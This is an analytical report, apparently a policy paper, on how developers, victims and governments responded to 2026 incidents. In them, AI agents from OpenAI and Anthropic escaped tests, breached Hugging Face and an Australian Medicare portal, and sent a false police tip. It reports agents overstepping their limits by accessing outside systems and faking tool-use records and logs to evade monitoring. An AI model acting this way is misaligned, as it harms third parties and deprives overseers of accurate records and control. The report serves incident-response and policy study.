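Both companies had the evidence they needed early on. The agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the message board on OpenAI's server at 05:04 UTC on July 11, less than half an hour after getting into Hugging Face's machines. From then on, both companies had copies of those credentials. Hugging Face also had the name of an OpenAI server in its records, but it is unclear when its investigators found the name or whether they recognized it.

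Neither company had a reason to look for the other. Hugging Face assumed it was dealing with an attacker, and wondered only whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. On that assumption, it made sense to call the police rather than ask every AI developer whether one of them had lost track of a test.

OpenAI also made a mistaken assumption. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), it believed it had fixed the problem with its agents after the server failure in early July and resumed work. Ten days later, it read about a swarm of AI agents at Hugging Face and asked about its data.

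A more specific public disclosure could have shortened the delay. Hugging Face described how the attacker behaved but published no server names, account names or other details that readers could search for in their own logs. It had reasons to withhold them, since such details can warn an attacker and expose innocent account holders. Sending the details privately to the security teams of the few companies able to run such agents would have avoided most of that risk. If they had included OpenAI's server name, somebody at OpenAI would probably have recognized it on July 16 or 17, saving about three days.

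Security teams routinely tell one another about leaked credentials, and this courtesy connected the investigations. The recipient knows what to do with such a message without having to trust the sender's account of what happened. This customary rule worked better than either company's judgment about whom to call, although Dynes and Aguirre expected plans and rules to serve responders poorly under uncertainty.

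### Suppliers, hosts and hired investigators

Several other firms took part, and the press initially misunderstood the role of at least one of them.

JFrog makes Artifactory, the software on the OpenAI server that supplied the agents with code packages. OpenAI ran its own copy, separate from JFrog's cloud service. It reported a first flaw to JFrog on July 6, before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the agents escaped through a different flaw two days later. JFrog then worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for one new version. The repairs protected everyone who installed the update, and neither of the two main companies could have provided that protection alone.

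Modal rents out computing power. One of its customers had left an application open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it as their base. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed this on July 28 but stressed that the fault lay in the customer's code. Some coverage nonetheless said the agents had accessed Modal's own systems. Forlini noted that Hugging Face updated its write-up on July 29 to clarify that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way".

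The cause of the intrusion affected both Modal's reputation and how many of its customers had to check their systems for intruders. Only one customer had to, because it had left its own system open to outsiders. If the barriers between customers had failed, all of them would have had to check.

Other early claims needed correcting. The site breached.company acknowledges that most outlets, including itself, had described a single agent working over a single weekend, when there were many agents and the activity lasted longer. KQED, citing Bloomberg, reported that three OpenAI models had been involved, while OpenAI's technical report names two. OpenAI's own announcement called the second model "pre-release", but a week later the company clarified that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release.

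Both companies hired outside investigators. OpenAI named CrowdStrike, a large security firm, which it hired to assist its outside lawyers and to check its understanding of what the models had done. In the United States, hiring investigators through lawyers can help a company keep their findings confidential. CrowdStrike's involvement therefore gives some assurance that the investigation was competent, but less assurance that the public has seen all the findings. noze similarly pointed out in July that Hugging Face's timeline was still a victim's report without outside forensic confirmation.

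### When the victim is not first

Hugging Face had a security team, detailed logs and the computing power to search them with AI. Most organizations that an agent might reach are less well equipped. Hugging Face was the first to respond in July, and it was the first victim that had people and tools monitoring its systems, but the agents had reached other outside parties earlier. They were running commands in the Modal customer's application and storing files in the Organization 1 account by July 9, two days before they got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI and Hugging Face have described both intrusions in their reports, but neither credits the customer or the account holder with raising an alarm.

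A well-equipped victim can miss the early stages of an incident. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the company's servers as early as May 13. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May 13 event in its technical report, though outside researchers thought the probing went beyond what the report described. OpenAI then privately notified Hugging Face of Wiedermann-Moeller's findings, about four months after the probing. Hugging Face did not respond to Reuters, so it may have seen the probing in May without saying so. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing led to a breach or was part of the July intrusion.

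Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July intrusion. That is possible, but the events of early July cast doubt on it. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had administrative control of one of its servers, a more serious problem than the one in May. It repaired the server, then restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. An earlier warning would have helped only if OpenAI had drawn a broader conclusion from it than it did from the July 5 discovery.

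Some incidents hardly have a victim who could respond. On the German wiki, a moderator was the first to notice the agents but had little chance of tracing the posts to a developer. The Philadelphia police handled the false tip correctly without realizing there had been an incident. Agents also misused RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity. When harm is spread thinly over a shared resource, there may be nobody who suffers enough of it to investigate.

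A count of known incidents will make victims look like better first responders than they are. Intrusions they catch become public within days, but those they miss become public only if an outsider happens to find them.

In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, suggests that any organization should know whether it can spot an AI operating inside its network and whether it can shut it down fast. Hugging Face could do both, though it took a weekend. An organization that can do neither depends on someone else noticing, most likely the developer, because it can watch its agents before they reach anybody. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate assumes that the people who received the alert would have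 stopped the test, which the staff on call on June 27 did not do.

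## The developer of the model

Only OpenAI could decide whether to stop the test on June 27, because nobody else controlled the models or the machines they ran on. A developer usually has that control over its models. It is also responsible for an incident to the extent that its choices led to it, and it has an interest in how people describe the incident afterwards, since customers, investors, regulators and courts may act on the description. A fire department at a house fire normally has the means to stop the damage, but no responsibility for the fire and no stake in how people describe it.

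Control, responsibility and interest can be split between parties. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an example. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard in its hacking tests, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute controlled the runs and had chosen the settings, Anthropic had made the model and could retrain it, and both had a reputation to protect.

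A contractor can also share the responsibility. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in four cases, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests that one outside partner had built. In these tests, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

### What only a developer can do

If a model has never left the company, only its developer can stop every run, cancel the credentials its agents hold, limit what the model can do, restrict access to its weights and halt its training. After release, customers run the model too, but the developer can still intervene as long as the model runs on the developer's service. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The system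 works alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so it may stop an agent only after the damage is done. It can also miss problems or interrupt legitimate work.

A developer can also withdraw a released model altogether. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that Anthropic withdrew its two newest models after the US government's order of June 12, three days after their public launch.

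OpenAI used nearly all of these powers in the ten days after its monitoring tool raised the alert about the hacking test. The dates and counts come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Stopped the active runs of the test and began disabling it across the research environment |
| July 20 | Terminated 6 software workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had made; blocked the test from starting again; at first denied research workloads all outbound network access |
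| By July 23 | Shut down the known workloads using the research model's family and locked down the weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Found one more saved version from the same family, which was getting little use, and shut it down |

OpenAI also moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Models could return to service only one workload at a time, with limited network access and closer monitoring.

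The July 29 entry shows that another version was still available six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. A company that trains models accumulates many saved versions, and it can restrict access only to those it knows about. Controlling a model therefore depends partly on good records, which are hard to assemble during an emergency.

Containment can also destroy evidence. If OpenAI's responders had deleted the agents' files on the outside platform without first preserving them, the link to Hugging Face might have taken longer to find.

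OpenAI had used some of the same powers on July 5, with much less effect. It revoked the agents' credentials and repaired the server they had taken over, but kept using the model, which could find another way out of a repaired environment. The later response also addressed the model.

### Telling those affected

Shutting down a model protects people its agents haven't reached yet. People the agents have already reached may need to repair something, and often only the developer knows who those people are.

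On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a batch of such cases. The models had run commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data or on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the real-world impact was minimal. It did not name the organizations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

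The 20 visa applications were among these cases. EconoTimes reported that none had been processed when they came to light. Catching the one filed in May might have prevented the other 19. An incident that harms nobody can still be worth detecting quickly, because the same test may run again.

Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false Philadelphia tip in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police on October 7. ABC News reported that the police had not known of the tip until then because the website had never forwarded it to them.

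The Australian case was more serious, and the notification went worse. In June, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Ministers later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them, in Australian time:

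1. The agent got into the portal early on June 19.
2. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by August 12, after a review that spanned billions of training and evaluation runs.
3. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.
4. Staff who checked that inbox once a day saw the email at 2:12 p.m. on September 11. They confirmed the flaw on September 15.
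5. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email had arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23 at the United Nations in New York, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The delay between the breach and the email is often given as 84 days, which counts from June 18, the American date of the breach, to September 10, the Australian date of the email. It is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

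OpenAI's email was fairly candid. The company wrote that a model had made the server carry out instructions, read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and it offered a briefing. However, it presented the incident as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email where outsiders report bugs. That would be sensible for a researcher who had found a flaw, but OpenAI's own agent had already used this one, which was reason enough to telephone someone senior.

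It had such contacts. Richard Marles, acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Altman may not have known about it. The agency was also slow, and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22.

The cases differ in where the time went:

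| Case | Event | Developer finds it | Affected party hears | Time before detection | Time from detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model's intrusion in a hacking test | January | August | By September 9 | About 7 months | Under 6 weeks |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, read September 11 | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | 9 days | Same day |
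| Anthropic model's police tip | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | About 10 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks |

A strict deadline starting at detection would have given Services Australia about four more weeks to fix a vulnerability in its server, but it would have done little for the police. The Hugging Face case was the fastest, largely because the victim had found the intrusion itself and could match its evidence with OpenAI's. When the developer had to find the incident alone, detection took weeks or months.

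### The case for letting developers lead

Someone has to direct the response when several parties hold pieces of it, and the developer is an obvious candidate. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The party that can stop an incident soonest and understand it best should lead the response.
2. Only the developer has access to the model, its logs and its weights.
3. Only the developer has the expertise to explain what the model did.
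4. The developer can act within hours, without an order or anyone else's consent.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the developer will use these advantages to help the people affected, even when doing so hurts the company.

Only the developer has access to the weights and the training process, but the logs belong to whoever runs the model. The UK institute had the records of its 43 runs and was able to publish its report on August 4, 80 days before Anthropic published its own analysis of the model's behavior.

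Developers have expertise that is hard to match. OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. An outsider without the model could not have discovered that. But METR's staff and Redwood Research's contractor could interpret the agents' behavior once OpenAI gave them access. Outsiders mostly lack access, so the premise about expertise adds less to the argument than it seems to.

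The strongest reason for the developer to respond to an incident is that it can act quickly, at least once it knows something is wrong. On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the test within hours of the alert, faster than any government could have ordered it to.

### Objections and the developers' replies

Developers have often learned of problems late, or known about them and not acted. Around May 26, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

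OpenAI has responded with a new procedure. Systems that read the models' reasoning are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. The important change is that pausing is now the default. Under the new rule, the staff on call on June 27, who saw no need to stop the test, would have needed a reason to let it continue. The procedure depends on OpenAI following it even when a pause is expensive.

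A second difficulty is that the company under investigation decides how far the investigation goes. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed that Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out another set of transcripts because Anthropic wrongly believed that Claude could not have reached the internet in those tests. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found the January intrusion in the missing set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

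A month later the company disclosed the visa applications and the police tip, which it considers much less severe. This is not a contradiction, but the company had set the threshold itself. It had also used its own model, Claude, as the reviewer, so a blind spot in Claude could have affected the search.

Anthropic says it limited the first search, which missed a case, because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. That is a reasonable choice, because waiting can also do harm. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI wanted to finish investigating the Medicare breach before it gave the Australian agencies a full report, and now says it should have shared its early findings. The delay left a government server exposed for another month. A developer can avoid much of this trade-off between speed and thoroughness by telling the affected party what it knows at once and sending corrections later.

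Staged notice leaves open who checks the developer's search of its own records. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6, Anthropic said its review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That may well be true, but lawmakers could hardly verify it. Sharing transcripts with METR is better because an outsider can examine them, and in August the process exposed a gap before METR had even received the transcripts. Letting the outsider choose which transcripts to see would be better still.

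Legal exposure is the objection developers find hardest to answer in public. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. Companies also have commercial reasons for caution. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, the same month it disclosed the false tip.

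Recent experience won't have reassured developers about disclosing incidents. Anthropic volunteered a report about events that had done little damage. The same day, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the disclosures had prompted the White House to require reporting. OpenAI's late email led to an Australian government task force, a review by several agencies and more momentum for AI safety legislation in 2027.

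Still, Anthropic's notice does not fit the strong version of the objection, that legal risk will keep developers silent. Without that notice, the police would probably never have learned of the tip. Developers also face consequences for disclosing late. OpenAI had to apologize in writing in September and again before the parliamentary committee in October, where it conceded that it had botched the handling, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported. We cannot rule out that legal risk keeps some developers silent, because nobody can count the incidents that companies found and kept to themselves.

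There is therefore a good case for the developer to lead in stopping the model, but a much weaker one for it to decide what to search for and when to tell victims. In those decisions, the developer's interest in how the event looks conflicts with the interests of the people it should inform.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI responded more broadly to these complaints by promising to set rules for itself. On September 5, while confirming its role in the German wiki incident, it said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting unexpected behavior and promised a framework in the coming weeks. According to a Reuters report cited in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks and said nothing.

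OpenAI kept the promise in 11 days. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, sets out which examples of misalignment the company will report, how its disclosure process works and what each report will include. The company also released six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. That process may matter more than the public reports, because the company's problem in May was that one team had seen something alarming and the people who ran incident response did not understand it.

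The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it or interpret it narrowly. Public reports about misalignment also serve a different purpose from notices to victims. The six reports could help readers understand how models misbehave, but an agency with a vulnerable server needs to be told which server it is, before the public finds out. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", a phrase that gives the company considerable discretion.

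The Medicare breach was an early test. Services Australia had had OpenAI's email for six days when the framework came out, and the prime minister told the public about the breach a week later. Information Age reports that the tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so it would be unfair to blame the company for all of that week. In its apology of September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to work with the country on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such events. By then the two sides had already had to work out who should hear first and who should make the announcement while an incident was under way.

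## Governments and their legal powers

OpenAI and the Australian government had to work out in the middle of an incident who should hear about it first. A law can settle that question in advance. It can also give officials powers that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Four of them matter in an AI incident:

- The power to be told obliges a company to report certain events to an authority by a deadline.
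- The power to investigate lets officials demand documents, question staff or examine a model themselves.
- The power to order action lets officials make a company stop a test, repair a system or withdraw a model.
- The power to act directly lets officials change a system themselves, without its owner's help.

An authority can have some legal powers over AI incidents without having others. If it receives reports but cannot investigate, it has to rely on the company's account of what happened. If it can order a shutdown but receives no reports, it may never learn that one is needed.

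Governments rarely act directly on other people's systems, but in 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove malicious code from hundreds of privately owned mail servers in the United States. Officials might do the same with a program spreading across ordinary computers. They could hardly do it with a model that runs only in its developer's data centers, because they would need the developer's staff to find every copy.

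### Reporting laws in the United States, Europe and China

The new AI laws mainly give governments the power to be told, and they differ in how much they add to it.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency office; for 24-hour reports, police or another suitable authority | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
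| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | The department can make rules and enforce some duties, and the attorney general can enforce others |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, including major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms | European AI Office | The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, seek its withdrawal and impose fines |
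| White House demand of October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a process still in development | None of its own |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, which makes that office a formal responder. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can submit reports too, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that hosts the reporting portal. The office must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public.

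Cal OES may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Victims and foreign governments are not on the list, so even if OpenAI had told California about the Medicare breach, Services Australia might still have had to wait for the company's email.

Enforcement is weak. Only the attorney general can sue, and only companies with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty. For them, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report but face no penalty if they don't. The law also does not let the state order anyone to stop a test. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does require companies to publish and follow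 a safety framework, which the attorney general can check them against.

New York's law sets stricter time limits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad, so New York could clarify the duty to report without passing another law.

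Illinois has also passed a reporting law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. A shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents the definition leaves out, so New York and Illinois will probably miss the same incidents as California.

SB 53 lets Cal OES recognize a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an equivalent standard if its reporting requirements are about as strict as the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and breaking that standard becomes a violation of state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable, but only against developers that declared they would follow it. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according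 to the law firm Davis Polk.

The EU has the widest powers. Its code of practice is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. In a comparison of the regimes, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, ask for a model to be restricted or recalled, and fine companies that refuse.

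The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the kind of cybersecurity breach that the code, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report. It is less certain that the duty covers a prototype OpenAI never meant to release, because the Act regulates models on the European market. The German wiki full of agents' posts is even harder to classify, since Constantin argues that it is neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm.

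China treats AI incidents as part of emergency management. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied those four phases to generative AI in guidelines that also sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

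Chinese regulators have their clearest power before a model is released. Since 2023, companies offering public AI services that could sway opinion or mobilize people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. These requirements would not have stopped the incidents of 2026, which mostly happened while a developer was still testing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China requires incident reporting, but that its rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They also find that its preparations for an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

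*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near-misses.

### Why SB 53 arguably missed the Hugging Face intrusion

On August 10, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

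SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. They cover access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, a catastrophe that has already happened, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A thief could copy the weights of the world's most capable model without creating a reportable incident under any of these, so long as nobody got hurt. The intrusion injured no one, which leaves only the category for deceptive models. It has four elements, and an incident must satisfy all of them:

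1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means of solving their task, and noted that public reports did not reveal whether they had tried to hide it. The METR investigation, published on August 26, did. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) cites its findings that agents faked records of their tool use and tried to alter logs to avoid detection. This element now looks satisfied.
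2. The deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got out through a software flaw, which defeats a control without deceiving anybody. The faked records fit better, because monitoring depends on accurate logs.
3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that. It excludes only tests meant to bring out the deceptive behavior itself, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. A lawyer for the company could reply that anyone who switches off a model's safeguards and tells it to hack is inviting it to defeat controls.
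4. The model's conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct. The intrusion matches two kinds on the list, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, but it came nowhere near the required scale. Arnold and Llerena regard it as too remote from a mass-casualty event.

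The last element decides the case. Snow's conclusion is defensible because the statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. One could argue against it that the element concerns risk rather than harm, and that some 700 agents breaking into another company revealed more risk than most people had assumed. The argument against Snow's conclusion is stronger now than it was on August 10, 16 days before METR's evidence of deception came out.

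Only OpenAI had those facts at the time. A developer has to decide whether an event meets the definition before anyone else can see the evidence, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no way to check that decision. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, complained at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

If the law had applied, it would have changed little in this case. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20, so its report would have been due by August 4, two weeks after it told the public. The report could have omitted how the agents got out, what OpenAI had asked them to do and whether there were earlier warnings. A duty to report would have mattered more for the wiki, because OpenAI had said nothing publicly about it before outside researchers did.

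### Amendments proposed since

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, meaning those in which a model could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

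That definition would plausibly cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, but it would leave out most of the stranger cases. The agents on the German wiki posted messages on a public site, and the model that contacted the Philadelphia police used a public form, so neither had to break through security controls or obtain anything confidential. The proposal improves on a definition that usually requires injuries, but OpenAI based it on the kind of incident it had already had to admit.

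California's legislature was then in the last days of its session. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the intrusion. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, which might have been more useful than another category of report.

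The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would strengthen three of the four powers. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents. Independent bodies would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown, and companies would follow procedures verified in advance. Newsom has already signed two laws that set up parts of this system. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

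A shutdown order would be most useful when a company sees a problem and continues anyway, as OpenAI did on June 27. But California knew nothing about that problem in June, so the new power would not have helped without wider reporting. An order would also reach only the copies of a model that the company could find, and OpenAI overlooked one in July.

The main recommendations still need legislation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature on them from January.

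### What US officials did after the intrusion

Federal officials had no AI reporting law to use, so they relied on whatever other powers they had.

The FBI can investigate crimes and obtain evidence that a company would prefer to keep to itself. Hugging Face reported the intrusion as a crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing on purpose would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and eventually faced an indictment or sanctions. The law targets people who knowingly or intentionally access computers without authorization. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the intrusion, so a criminal investigation could establish facts but might never lead to charges.

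On August 3, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing as soon as possible, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). They wanted to know how the models had got past their safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner.

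Casar's questions of August 10 were more detailed. OpenAI answered on August 31, largely by pointing to its conference talk, its blog post and reports by other organizations. Two days later Casar called the response insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs, said how many times its models had reached the internet without authorization, or named any government agency it had told about the incident. It had earlier told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with the authorities, but outsiders could not tell which ones or when.

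Casar set a new deadline of September 15 but could not enforce it, because individual members of Congress cannot issue subpoenas on their own, as committees can. A letter can still embarrass a company, and these letters put specific unanswered questions on the record for anyone with stronger powers to pursue.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta may be the official best placed to do so. Mission Local reported that he has announced an investigation into the intrusion. Cal OES's view is that the event wasn't reportable, but SB 53 also penalizes large developers for misleading statements about catastrophic risk and for breaking their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks must address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. A case on those grounds would depend on what OpenAI had promised, so a company that promised less would be safer.

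The White House was slower to respond but went further. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, in late September. Hoefer recounts that in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

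Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It has to rely on the powers of the agencies its members run. Andrew Ferguson, one of its leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. Existing laws can also give the government a great deal of power when they apply. The June export-control order, for example, led Anthropic to withdraw two models, although it concerned foreign access rather than an incident.

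At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, in charge of designing a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance, which has its own channels for reports.

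Michael's system was still unfinished in mid-November, when Michael briefed the task force on talks with AI companies about standard reporting procedures. The task force also urged federal agencies to limit, for the next 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily reported critical incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports both details, but they deserve some caution because it is a news item on a software vendor's website and relies partly on an unnamed official.

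The task force first threatened companies that failed to report, then within about a month offered protection to those that did. The offer may work better because it addresses the legal risk of writing candid reports. But a promise of restraint from federal agencies would not bind Bonta or a private plaintiff. Congress could pass something firmer. In November, House members outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set national minimum standards for AI legislation, and a separate SAFE AI Act.

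### How much companies should have to report

The best argument for narrow triggers is that officials can read only a limited number of reports. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the state does not want a report each time an AI company has a security problem. Anthropic's second search of its records flagged millions of transcripts for review. If a law covered every unexpected action by a model, the few urgent reports could easily get lost among thousands of others.

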